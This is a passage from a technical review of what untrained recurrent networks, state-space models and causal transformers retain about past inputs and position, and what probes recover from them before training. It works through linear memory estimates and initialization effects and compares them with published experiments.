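Each gate is a logistic function of its own weighted sum of z(t) and h(t−1). In Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder these sums are small. A product of 500 weights and 500 word-vector entries, all uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, has a standard deviation of about 0.075, and feedback from the other units raises this only to about 0.08. With zero biases, the gates of the first layer therefore stay within a few hundredths of 0.5. The tanh is almost linear for such small values, which leaves

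c(t) ≈ (½I + ¼U)·c(t−1) + ½V·z(t).

The factor ¼ arises because the output gate halves the cell value on its way out and the input gate halves it again on its way back in.

This is a linear random network. The entries of U have a standard deviation of 0.058, so the eigenvalues of U fill a disc of radius 0.058 × √500, or about 1.29. The eigenvalues of ½I + ¼U fill a disc of radius 0.32 around 0.5, so the largest is about 0.82. The slowest-decaying component of the state takes about 3.5 steps to halve, while a typical one halves at every step.

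To find how much of the state's variance comes from the word k steps back, one expands (½I + ¼U)^k in powers of U. For a large random matrix, the different powers contribute almost independently, and the variance is proportional to

C(k,0)²·0.25^k + C(k,1)²·0.25^(k−1)·0.104 + … + C(k,k)²·0.104^k,

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k, and 0.104 is the square of 0.32. In symbol-recall theory, the correct word stands out from the alternatives by √(500 × share) standard deviations. The last column converts this into accuracy for 1,000 equally likely words.

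| Steps back | Share of variance | Word named correctly (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | >99.9% |
| 1 | 20% | >99.9% |
| 2 | 10% | >99.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 97% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 78% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 47% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

A linear readout should therefore be able to recover roughly the last five words from the state of an untrained LSTM of this kind. The estimates for distant words are probably too high, because they assume that interference is spread evenly over the state, but old words persist mainly in the slowest components, where they interfere with one another.

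### Comparing the estimate with experiments

Zhang and Bowman published the word-identity results as curves without listing the accuracies, so we can mainly compare their shape with the theory. The theory correctly predicts a peak at the nearest words and a decline on both sides. It also explains why the peak flattens in higher layers. If each layer halves its contents at every step, the first layer weights the current word and the ones before it by 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The second layer fades this already faded signal again, which gives weights of 1, 1, ¾, ½. The word three steps back then accounts for 8% of the variance, up from 1% in the first layer. In a bidirectional encoder, the second layer also receives words from the other direction, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

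The current word's share falls from 75% to 34% in the same example, which may be why probes tag words less accurately from the untrained second layer. But the theory doesn't explain why probes identify immediate neighbours better from the first layer. By this calculation, the second layer retains those neighbours at least as strongly, and probes on both layers should be close to perfect. The first layer may be easier for a probe to learn from.

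The theory leaves out several features of the experiment. A nonlinear probe can do better than the estimate, because identifying the current word and subtracting its contribution would remove more than half of the interference with earlier words. The probe can also predict neighbours from ordinary word patterns, since the sentences are real text. But a probe that must learn 1,000 answers from a limited corpus may fall short of the best readout. Finally, earlier words affect only the forward half of the state and later words only the backward half, so the relevant number of units is 500, not 1,000.

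Measurements from a more recent experiment can be used to check the linear approximation. Reddy (2026), in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations*, studied 64-unit networks on a task that requires copying random four-bit patterns. One measurement was the share of the state's squared change between steps that can be predicted from the current state, without knowing the next input.

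The approximation gives this share. Suppose gates near 0.5 halve the state at every step, and each input adds an independent contribution with variance q. The state then has variance q/(1−¼) = 4q/3. Its predictable movement is minus half its current value, with variance q/3, and the new input adds an unpredictable movement with variance q. The predictable share is therefore (q/3)/(q/3 + q), or 25%. Reddy measured 27% in both untrained LSTMs and untrained GRUs. GRUs are simpler gated networks whose linear approximation at initialization has the same matrix, ½I + ¼U.

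A plain tanh network has no gates to carry its state over. If its recurrent weights lie between −1/√64 and 1/√64, a common default, the squared spectral radius is about ⅓ and the same calculation gives a predictable share of ⅔. Reddy measured 66%. After training, the share rose to about 94% in the gated networks and fell to 55% in the plain one. Reddy measured movement over a single step, not recall, but the result supports treating untrained gated networks as linear, as the memory estimate does.

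### Biases and initial weights

The memory time of an untrained LSTM depends heavily on its biases. With no feedback through the recurrent weights U, a forget gate with value f keeps a fraction f of the cell value at each step. A forget-gate bias of ln(T−1) sets the gate to 1−1/T, so the contents last about T steps. For a memory of 20 steps, the bias is 2.9 and the gate is 0.95.

With feedback, however, the matrix becomes (1−1/T)I + ¼U if the other two gates remain at 0.5. Small activity then dies out only if the spectral radius of U is below 4/T, or 0.2 for a memory of 20 steps. Giving the input gate the opposite bias, −ln(T−1), loosens this condition to a spectral radius below 2, because the gate then starts at 1/T and the feedback term shrinks to U/(2T).

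Many practitioners start the forget gate with a bias of 1, which opens it to 0.73. With this bias and Zhang and Bowman's other weights, an encoder's largest eigenvalue would be about 1.05. Small activity would grow until the units left their linear range, and the estimates above would no longer apply. This one default setting can therefore make two untrained LSTMs of the same size very different baselines.

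Wieting and Kiela compared random LSTMs with echo state networks and wrote that it was unclear whether random LSTMs have the echo state property. For small inputs, the linear approximation suggests that the answer depends on the initial weights. Their standard range for these weights was ±1/√d, where d is the number of units per direction. This gives U a spectral radius of about 0.58 at any size, and the largest eigenvalue of the approximation is 0.64. This doesn't prove that the full LSTM has the property, because its gates also depend on its state.

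They also tried other ways of drawing the weights and tested the resulting sentence vectors on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or similarity. The vectors had 4,096 dimensions, with 2,048 units per direction. One can calculate the largest eigenvalue for each method from the number of units.

| Initial weights | Largest eigenvalue (approximation) | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±1/√d | 0.64 | 81.8 |
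| He initialization (variance 2/d) | 0.85 | 82.3 |
| Uniform, ±0.1 | 1.15 | 80.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 11.8 | 69.4 |

The scores drop when the eigenvalue exceeds 1, slightly at first and then drastically. A weight range of ±0.1, which was safe with Zhang and Bowman's 500 units, is too wide for 2,048 units. Changing the weights in the same way had almost no effect on a random projection without recurrence. However, these scores don't measure recall, and large input weights could also lower them by saturating the gates.

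### Whole sentences in one vector

Many probing studies condense a sentence into one vector before probing it. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ten probing tasks that Wieting and Kiela later used. In the word-content task, the probe must identify which of 1,000 medium-frequency words a sentence contains. The table also gives results for the length and swapped-word tasks, on sentences of 5 to 28 words.

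The LSTMs had two layers of 512 units per direction and read pre-trained word vectors. Conneau and colleagues took the sentence vector to be either the last state or each unit's maximum value over the sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Sentence vector | Length | Word content | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 50.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, last state | 36.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 |
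| Untrained LSTM, maximum | 73.3 | 88.8 | 70.6 |
| LSTM trained on English–French translation, maximum | 80.1 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| LSTM trained as an autoencoder, maximum | 99.1 | 17.5 | 71.9 |

The weak results of the untrained last state are consistent with a network that forgets quickly. A probe can recover a word well from this state only if the word came near the end. It also can't distinguish long sentences by length, because the average state drifts towards a fixed value after a reset. With a largest eigenvalue of 0.82, only 14% of the slowest part of this drift remains after ten words. A probe for position in an untrained LSTM should therefore work for the first few words and then fail, unless the text itself indicates the position.

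Taking the maximum makes the vector less dependent on memory, because each word can affect the maximum when it is read. The maximum also tends to be larger for longer sentences, so it reveals length. An average reveals length too, because it varies less when it includes more words. Success at predicting sentence length is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent network counts or remembers.

Conneau and colleagues attribute part of the untrained network's success to its random recurrent matrix, which they say acts as a form of positional encoding. This agrees with the linear theory, in which each later step multiplies a word's vector by the matrix again. A linear probe did almost as well as a nonlinear one on most tasks. In detecting swapped words from the untrained max-pooled network, for example, the linear probe scored 70.3% and the nonlinear one 70.6%.

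In Conneau and colleagues' tests, an untrained LSTM with max pooling scored 73.3% at detecting whether a random noun or verb had been replaced, while averaged word vectors scored 54.2%. Word order alone shouldn't help much with this task, and they concluded that other properties of the architecture must be responsible. But Wieting and Kiela's random LSTMs scored only 49.7% on the same task, which is chance, and 55.2% at detecting swapped words.

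Padding may explain the difference. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes those zeros, any negative maximum becomes zero. Wieting and Kiela found that this had inflated scores on several sentence-classification tasks when the batches were sorted by length, because it affected one class more than the other. In a set of film reviews, it altered 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those belonged to the same class. They didn't test whether padding explains the replaced-word result. But nearly all of the max-pooled LSTMs in Conneau and colleagues' study, trained or not, scored about 73% on that task, while those using the last state scored between 49% and 56%. This suggests that the higher scores came from the pooling step rather than from anything the networks had learned.

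Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 94.1% on word content, the task of recognising which words occur in a sentence, and their echo state network scored 92.4%. The trained encoder InferSent scored about the same, at 93.5%. A random projection without recurrence scored 97.1%. Recurrence slightly hurts on this task because it mixes each word with its neighbours. The echo state networks did better than the LSTMs on length and swapped words, but Wieting and Kiela had also tuned more of the echo state networks' settings, including spectral radii from 0.4 to 1.0.

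Much of this performance comes from the trained word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela randomised those too, their best random encoder scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the ten sentence-classification and similarity tasks than their best one with trained vectors. A probe can learn to use a word's random vector only if that word appears in the probe's training data.

### Speech

Random recurrent networks are strong baselines for speech too. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed speech-processing models for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Two of the models used GRUs, one trained to match spoken captions with images and the other to transcribe speech.

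A linear probe identified the current phoneme from the state at a single moment nearly as well in untrained networks as in trained ones, and it did better in the higher layers of the untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that each layer mixes in a little more of the recent sound, which makes phonemes easier to separate. The linear approximation supports this, since a GRU with gates near 0.5 keeps a usable trace of only a few steps, and a phoneme is also only a few steps long. In the same study, the probe's scores did not improve with depth in an untrained transformer, which has no such local recurrence.

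Trained and untrained networks diverged from the first recurrent layer onward when the probe instead had to predict which phonemes occurred anywhere in an utterance, based on the average of all states. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to the random activities averaging out to around zero. Another reason applies to linear networks, where the average state is a fixed matrix times the average input, apart from effects at the ends. Recurrence therefore adds nothing that a linear probe couldn't get directly from the averaged sound features.

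Chrupała and colleagues note that if they had used only the single-moment probe, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how these networks encode phonemes. They recommend always testing randomly initialized models and combining local probes with probes of whole utterances.

### Why training can make recall worse

Zhang and Bowman's probes recover the inputs better from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones, but this doesn't show that untrained LSTMs preserve their inputs better, as a workshop version of their paper says. Their trained autoencoders reproduced sentences almost perfectly, even without attention, which would give the decoder access to each position. The final states must therefore have held nearly all the words, yet the probe identified neighbouring words less accurately from the autoencoders' states than from untrained ones. Conneau and colleagues found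 the same pattern for word content, where the autoencoder scored 17.5% and the untrained network 88.8%. They too suspect that the information is present in a form their probes can't easily read.

Random weights give each word a vector nearly orthogonal to all the others, which helps a probe identify the word. Training often gives similar words similar vectors, which makes tagging easier but exact identification harder. Training can also free up room in the state by discarding details the task doesn't need.

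The number of units still limits recall when networks are trained specifically for it. In *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to output the p-th number from the end of a random sequence. The sequences varied in length from 10 to 15, so the target's position varied too, and a network had to keep the last p numbers at all times. Plain recurrent networks with one layer of N units learned to do this for p up to about N, as the capacity limit would suggest. LSTMs did worse and had not solved any case with p = 10 by the end of training, even with 20 units. Illium and colleagues think the LSTMs needed longer training because they have about four times as many weights as plain networks of the same size.

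Some designers now deliberately leave the storage of inputs random. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, study networks that learn from a continuous stream without keeping past data, so the error at one step can't correct how the network stored an earlier input. Their network therefore stores each input through fixed random projections, under an address computed from the current input, the previous input and a clock. It learns how to retrieve what it stored and how quickly to forget it. Elsayed and colleagues report that it outperforms other recurrent networks at recalling associations and at language modelling in this setting. They describe the fixed projections as reservoir computing applied only to writing to memory, while the trained forgetting rates determine how long the network remembers.

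## State-space models at initialization

State-space models, which are used for text, audio and other long sequences, have a linear recurrence in each layer and nonlinear steps between the recurrences. The recurrence is linear by design, whereas an untrained LSTM behaves like a linear recurrent network only when its inputs are small. Designers also choose the eigenvalues of the recurrence at initialization, usually to give it a long memory. Since the eigenvalues of a noise-free linear network determine its memory function, one can calculate much of what an untrained state-space model retains.

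### The layer and its step size

A typical layer treats each of the E numbers in a token's vector as a separate channel. For a channel with input u, it keeps a state h of N numbers that follows a differential equation, h′ = A·h + B·u. To apply this to a sequence, the layer assumes that each input lasts for a time Δ, the step size, which gives

h(t) = e^(ΔA)·h(t−1) + A⁻¹(e^(ΔA) − I)B·u(t).

In most recent versions A is diagonal, so each component of the state is multiplied at every step by its own factor e^(Δaₙ), which is an eigenvalue of the recurrence. A common choice, S4D-Lin, sets aₙ = −½ + iπn. Every eigenvalue then has magnitude e^(−Δ/2), and the imaginary part of aₙ makes the component rotate as it decays. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.9995 as a typical magnitude, for Δ = 0.001. At that magnitude a component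 takes about 1,400 steps to halve, compared with 14 for Δ = 0.1. Different channels usually get different step sizes Δ.

The layer's state has E·N numbers, N for each of its E channels, so a readout can reconstruct at most the equivalent of N past token vectors. For an ordinary recurrent network as wide as its token vectors, the limit is one. Identifying a token requires recovering much less of the variance than reconstructing its vector does. If a readout recovers a share MC(k) of each channel's variance, the correct token scores about √(E·MC(k)) standard deviations above the average wrong token. With 768 channels and a share of 2%, the readout can correctly identify about three quarters of tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000.

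For S4D-Lin with 32 complex components and Δ = 0.01, the rotations repeat every 200 steps, and the state resembles a Fourier series of the last 200 inputs. With independent inputs, the memory function is about 0.28 at most lags up to 200 and about 0.04 at lags from 200 to 400. In principle, a readout of all 768 channels could therefore decode almost any of the last 200 tokens.

### History as polynomial coefficients

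These eigenvalues come from a theory that treats memory as curve fitting. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020) asked in *HiPPO* how a network could keep the best polynomial approximation of its input history and update it at every step. The state consists of the polynomial's N coefficients, and the updates are linear.

The update depends on which part of the input history the polynomial has to fit. Fitting a sliding window of fixed length gives the update of an earlier model, the Legendre Memory Unit. This update needs to remove the input that is leaving the window, but that input is no longer available, so the unit estimates it from its coefficients. The version called LegS fits the entire history, giving every part equal weight. With a single coefficient, LegS keeps the running average of all inputs so far.

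Gu and colleagues tested both methods on a random but smooth signal of a million steps. With 256 units, both reconstructed it accurately, while an LSTM failed even on sequences of 1,000 steps. This is consistent with the capacity limit of N, because neighbouring values of a smooth signal are strongly correlated. The error bounds for LegS also depend on how smooth the input is.

If the million inputs were independent, the 256 coefficients would recover an average of 0.026% of each input's variance. With an exact polynomial fit, the memory function after T steps would be about N²/T, or 0.07, for the newest and oldest inputs, but only 0.00016 for inputs in the middle. Polynomials are most flexible at the ends of an interval, so LegS should recall the beginning of a sequence better than its middle. A sequence of token vectors is closer to independent inputs than to a smooth curve, so the reconstruction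 of the smooth signal is weak evidence about recall of tokens.

### Eigenvalues in a ring

The Linear Recurrent Unit draws its eigenvalues at random instead of using polynomials. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues started from a dense linear network with standard Gaussian weights, whose eigenvalues fill the unit disc as the network grows. They then replaced it with a diagonal network and drew the eigenvalues directly, first from that disc and later from a ring near its edge. The unit mixes all channels into one state, unlike the layers described above.

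The ring from which the eigenvalues are drawn determines how fast the untrained unit loses past inputs. With eigenvalues from the full disc, the input at lag k accounts on average for 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of a component's variance. The table compares the full disc with a ring between radii 0.9 and 0.999, for 256 complex units and 1,000 equally frequent symbols. The accuracies come from the symbol-recall formula, with each component weighted by how much it retains.

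| Lag | Full disc: share of variance | Full disc: symbol named | Ring: share of variance | Ring: symbol named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | >99% | 9.6% | >99% |
| 1 | 17% | >99% | 8.4% | >99% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 59% | 5.0% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 12% | 2.8% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% | 20% |

These figures are for eigenvalues that point in all directions around the circle, so that each step turns an old input into a very different vector. For their hardest task, with sequences of 16,000 steps, Orvieto and colleagues had to restrict the eigenvalue angles to the range from 0 to π/10. One step then rotates a component by at most 18 degrees, and the vectors for neighbouring lags have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. A simple readout for the previous token would score the current token almost as high. An initialization that suits very long sequences can therefore make the order of recent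 tokens harder to decode.

The unit also scales each component's input by √(1−|λ|²), where λ is the component's eigenvalue. Without this scaling, the squared length of the state would be about 24 times that of its input for the ring in the table. The scaling does not affect an ideal readout, but it keeps slow components from dominating a regularized probe.

*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) disputes the reasoning behind the Linear Recurrent Unit's initialization. It shows that the standard Gaussian initialization becomes unstable over long sequences, so matching its eigenvalues doesn't guarantee stability. In a finite network, an eigenvalue can fall slightly outside the unit disc, and one of magnitude 1.01 amplifies an input by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The Linear Recurrent Unit avoids this by keeping every eigenvalue's magnitude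 below 1, but a dense linear network used as a random baseline may still be unstable.

### Why placement matters for the readout

When two units have close eigenvalues, a readout has to magnify the small differences between their activities, as in the earlier two-unit network with feedback weights of 0.5 and 0.51. Suppose the two units have received only two inputs. Recovering the older input multiplies independent errors in the units' activities by 141 if the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.98, and by 0.71 if they are 1 and −1.

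Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, studied the same problem for whole sequences. If the eigenvalues are distinct and there are at least as many units as inputs in the sequence, a linear map can in principle recover the sequence exactly. With real eigenvalues, however, the recovery's sensitivity to error grows exponentially with the number of units. Complex eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle avoid this amplification.

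In one experiment, images of handwritten digits were fed into random linear networks one pixel at a time and reconstructed from the final state. Only the most recent pixels could be recovered when the eigenvalues were drawn from the full disc, but the whole image could be recovered when their magnitudes were at least 0.99. Training the network and a linear decoder together worked much better still, giving nearly perfect reconstruction of all 784 pixels with 256 units. This is possible because images are far from random sequences.

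### Mamba's input-dependent decay

In Mamba, a state-space model for language and other data, the decay depends on the input. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, compute the step size for each token from the token's own vector. A large step erases the old state and writes in the new input, while a small step preserves the state and mostly ignores the input. With one component per channel and a = −1, this becomes a gated network,

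h(t) = (1−g)·h(t−1) + g·u(t),

where the gate g is a logistic function of the input.

At initialization the model sets aₙ = −(n+1) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It draws each channel's bias so that the step size is between 0.001 and 0.1 when the token contributes nothing. The gate above would then start between 0.001 and 0.095, whereas the gates of an untrained LSTM with zero biases start near 0.5. The table shows how many steps a component takes to halve in a channel with 16 components.

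| Step size | Slowest component | Fastest component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.4 |

The token's contribution multiplies these times by a factor. If it adds 0.5 to the bias, a small step size grows by a factor of about 1.6 and the memory shortens by the same factor. Before training, these changes are random, so what the model remembers depends on the input, but not in a useful way.

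Mamba's eigenvalues are real and positive, which is the badly conditioned case. Gu and Dao report that real values still work well for text, and suggest that complex ones mainly help with continuous data such as audio. Mamba's input weights B also depend on the token, so each token enters the components of a channel in different proportions. This makes the components less redundant than in a network with fixed input weights. For numerical inputs, the state then contains products of inputs, and linear memory theory no longer applies. For tokens, the product of two random functions of a token is still a fixed vector for that token, so the random-codebook picture still holds approximately.

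### What initial memory does to learning

A network's initial memory also affects what it can learn. Suppose we train a linear readout w of the state x to match a target y. The gradient of the mean squared error is 2(C·w − E[x·y]), where C is the state covariance, so the target affects learning only through its covariance with the state. If inputs are independent over time and the target is an input so old that the state has lost it, that covariance is zero and the gradient contains no information about the task.

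Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, develop this argument for state-space layers. They conclude that a long but imprecise memory is a better starting point than a short and accurate one, because even a weak trace of an old input can guide learning. The argument applies most strictly to independent inputs, because in correlated data an input the network still retains can provide evidence about one it has lost.

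The idea was tested on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six long-sequence tasks. In one condition all weights were trained, and in the other the eigenvalues stayed at their initial values, as in a reservoir. The table shows the best accuracy of six runs, in percent, on two of the tasks. In PathX, the model must decide from a sequence of pixels whether a path connects two points.

| Initial eigenvalues | Image, trained | Image, fixed | PathX, trained | PathX, fixed |
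|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | 86.8 | 87.7 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Those of a random matrix | 82.0 | 73.3 | 87.7 | 82.0 |
| Real, evenly spaced | 78.2 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 66.9 |

On four of the six tasks, the best run with fixed S4D-Lin eigenvalues beat the best run with trained ones. Training the eigenvalues helped the other two schemes, which had shorter initial memory, but they still did worse than S4D-Lin. Guan and colleagues also measured memory functions before and after training on a related path-finding task. Training lengthened the shorter memories, but they remained shorter than S4D-Lin's memory before training. The readout weights changed much more than the eigenvalues did. A re-initialized copy of such a model may therefore have nearly the same memory as the trained model and differ mainly in how the later weights use it.

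*How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson, 2026) analyses small linear networks that start with almost no memory because their feedback weight b is zero. An input from k steps ago reaches the output multiplied by bᵏ. At b = 0 the slope of bᵏ is zero for every k above 1, so only the previous input can start the growth of memory. If the inputs are independent and a task depends only on the one from 100 steps back, b receives no training signal, which supports the case for a long initial memory.

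Whether memory grows also depends on how correlated the inputs are. Fokam and colleagues proved that b becomes positive only if the ratio of the target's correlation with the previous input to its correlation with the current input exceeds the correlation between those two inputs. In one example, the target's correlation with earlier inputs falls by a factor of 0.6 per step. With independent inputs, b settles at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.3, b settles at 0.41. With an input correlation of 0.6, training first builds some memory and then removes it all, because the current input supplies everything the task needs. With an input correlation of 0.9, b settles at −0.5, and the network responds to changes in its input.

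A probe of the network that ends with b = 0 would still recover 36% of the previous input's variance from the correlation alone. These results come from networks that start near zero, so they don't show that training would erase the long memory of a state-space model. When Fokam and colleagues gave their network a second unit, training in the strongly correlated cases left one unit with b = 0.6 and the other with b = 0. The unit with b = 0 passes on the current input, a path that state-space models include by design.

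### What a probe should find before training

A probe for the previous token should do very well on an untrained Mamba model, partly because each layer applies a short convolution before the recurrence. This convolution, usually four tokens wide, adds the latest tokens together with random weights, so the previous token enters the recurrence about as strongly as the current one. Most probes read a layer's output, which has far fewer numbers than its state but should still be enough to identify the previous token. If that token accounts for 5% of the variance of 768 outputs, it stands out by 6.2 standard deviations, and an ideal readout would identify it among 1,000 equally frequent tokens with over 99% accuracy.

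Without the convolution, recent tokens should be easier to identify than to put in order. In slowly decaying channels, neighbouring tokens leave traces of similar strength, and when the angles are small, the traces also have similar directions. The probe therefore has to rely on channels with large step sizes to tell the previous token from the one before it. At long lags, its score should depend heavily on whether it reads the full state or only the output.

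Position should be decodable over a much longer range in an untrained state-space model than in an untrained LSTM, because the state drifts more slowly after a reset. If the inputs have a non-zero average, the drift in Mamba's slowest components is 10% complete after 100 tokens and 63% complete after 1,000. Orvieto, De and colleagues use the extreme case in their proof, in which a component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 receives a constant input and so counts the steps.

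It is unclear whether anyone has run a previous-token probe on an untrained state-space language model. The memory functions that Guan and colleagues measured before training amount to such a probe, but for random numbers instead of tokens, and they caution that their results don't extend directly to Mamba.

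## Untrained transformers: position and previous tokens

In a recurrent network with the echo state property, the influence of the starting state fades, and so does any information about how long ago the network started. If the inputs have the same statistics throughout a long sequence, the states at steps 1,000 and 2,000 have the same distribution, so no probe can decode which of the two steps a state came from. Once the starting state's influence has faded, the network can encode absolute position only if the input does.

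Unlike recurrent networks, causal transformers, the design behind most language models, can draw directly on every token so far. Before training, they roughly average these tokens. An average of 10 tokens differs statistically from an average of 1,000, so the state contains some information about position even when the model isn't given any. But averaging gives the previous token no special weight, whereas an untrained recurrent network remembers recent tokens best.

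A transformer keeps one vector for each position, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Each layer adds the output of an attention step to this vector, and then the output of a small feedforward network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Before each step, layer normalization rescales the vectors to a standard size. In the attention step, position m computes a score for every position n up to and including m, since a causal mask hides later positions. The score is the dot product of a query vector from m and a key vector from n, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of value vectors from these positions, multiplied by one more matrix. Several attention heads do this in parallel. A probe reads the vector at one position after a given layer.

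### Reading back an input

Attention without a mask does not use the order of the tokens, so most designs supply position explicitly. Some add a vector for each position to the token embeddings. Others use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between two positions.

When a model adds position vectors to its token vectors, a probe for position mostly recovers an input. If both kinds of vector consist of 768 random numbers of the same typical size, the earlier calculation for random codebooks implies that the correct position stands out by √768, or about 28, standard deviations before the first layer. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that linear probes identified a patch's place among 196 with practically 100% accuracy in the first two blocks of several trained vision transformers, which treat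 an image as a sequence of patches.

Position vectors can also raise the scores of probes for other properties. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to predict the distance to each part of a scene. On a vision transformer with random weights, the mean error was about 0.107, and pretraining reduced it by only 23%. The paper attributes the random model's score to its position encodings, presumably because the lower part of a photograph usually shows nearer things. It leaves open how much worse the probe would do without them, and a model without position encodings is needed to find out what the architecture itself contributes.

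### Position in the size of the state

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed an untrained transformer language model. It had states of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer and sequences of 512 positions. All weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in GPT's initialization. The researchers fed the model random vectors instead of token embeddings so that a probe could not memorise the order of particular sequences.

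Attention in this model is almost uniform. For width d, H heads and weights with standard deviation σ, the attention scores have mean zero and variance d²σ⁴/H, which is 0.0079 here. Their standard deviation is therefore 0.09, so each token visible from position m typically gets a weight within about 9% of 1/m.

The attention output is then close to an average of m independent random vectors, multiplied by a matrix. Because the vectors partly cancel out, each entry of the output has variance

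d²σ⁴/m,

or about 0.094/m. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, measured this in a random attention block with 32 positions, and the standard deviation fell almost exactly as 1/√m.

A readout can estimate this variance from the 768 entries of a single output with a relative error of about √(2/768), or 5%. Since the variance is proportional to 1/m, the estimate of m has the same relative error. Later positions are therefore harder to decode precisely, with an error of about 5 positions at position 100 and 26 at position 500.

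Later steps in the model make the task even harder. The layer adds the attention output to the token's own vector, and layer normalization then divides out the overall size. Some information about position survives because the relative sizes of the two vectors change with position. The token's own vector has a variance of 0.0004 per entry everywhere, and the attention output's variance is larger than this up to about position 236 and smaller after that. The random matrices make the attention output larger in some entries than in others, so the pattern of variances across entries still depends on position after normalization, as Chi and colleagues show.

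Chi and colleagues froze a random 12-layer model and trained a probe to predict each token's position. Always guessing the middle of the sequence would give a mean error of 128 positions. The probe's error was lower than that, and it fell further when the probe read higher layers. They suggest that lower layers give worse results because the variances there are tiny, which makes the probe hard to train. Without a causal mask, the effect disappears because every position averages over the same tokens.

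### What a linear probe can see

The probe in this experiment had a layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums) between two linear maps, so it was nonlinear. A linear probe of the first attention output would have failed. With these inputs, the output has mean zero at every position, and only its spread depends on position. Any weighted sum of its entries is therefore uncorrelated with position, and the best linear regression always predicts the middle position. The same symmetry prevented linear probes of tanh networks from recovering functions of even degree, but it doesn't limit a probe that can square its inputs.

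In a complete language model, however, a linear probe may find some position information after all. One reason is that activation functions in the MLPs treat positive and negative inputs differently. Li and colleagues showed that this pushes the outputs for unrelated inputs towards a common direction. In a simplified MLP with ReLU units, the outputs for two independent inputs have an average cosine similarity of 1/π, or 0.32. If the next attention layer averages m such outputs, the common part remains while the rest shrinks. Once the average is rescaled to length 1, its component along the common direction is approximately

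√(m/(m + π − 1)).

This component is 0.56 at position 1, 0.91 at position 10 and 0.99 at position 100. A linear probe can read it directly, although it changes little after the first few dozen positions. Li and colleagues found the common direction in full untrained models, but did not probe for position. The final states for unrelated random sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.46 in a full model and almost zero in one without MLPs.

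A start token provides another linear cue to position. Many language models put the same special token before every text. Uniform attention gives this token a weight of 1/m at position m, so the output contains a fixed vector multiplied by 1/m. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses this to prove that one causal layer without position encodings can write the absolute position into a single entry of the state.

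That proof uses hand-picked weights, but random weights produce a noisy version of the same signal. At position m, the best linear readout of the attention output recovers 1/m with an error of about 1/√(768m), because the other tokens interfere. At position 10, the estimate is 0.100 ± 0.011, which narrows the position to between 9 and 11. At position 100, it is 0.010 ± 0.0036, which is compatible with any position from about 73 to 156.

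So a linear probe on an untrained causal model should locate the first tokens of a text fairly well and the rest only roughly. A nonlinear probe should do better, particularly if the texts have no start token.

### Position in the similarity of states

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy proposed another way in which position could be present. Averages at neighbouring positions include almost the same tokens, so their states should be similar. With uniform attention and independent tokens, one can calculate the similarity exactly. The averages at positions i and j, with i before j, share the first i tokens. Their dot product is proportional to i/(i·j) = 1/j and their lengths to 1/√i and 1/√j, so their cosine similarity is

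√(i/j).

The attention output at position 100 thus has similarities of 0.995, 0.71 and 0.10 with the outputs at positions 99, 50 and 1, respectively.

Zuo and colleagues measured this pattern with an adjacency score. For each position, they took all pairs of positions up to that point and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar state. Random vectors score about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. They used small six-layer transformers and four tasks on short digit strings, such as adding numbers or reversing a sequence. The first two rows of the table give ranges over the four tasks, and the other rows give results for the reversal task.

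| Model | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard weights | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Trained | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Untrained, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Untrained, mean weight 8 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

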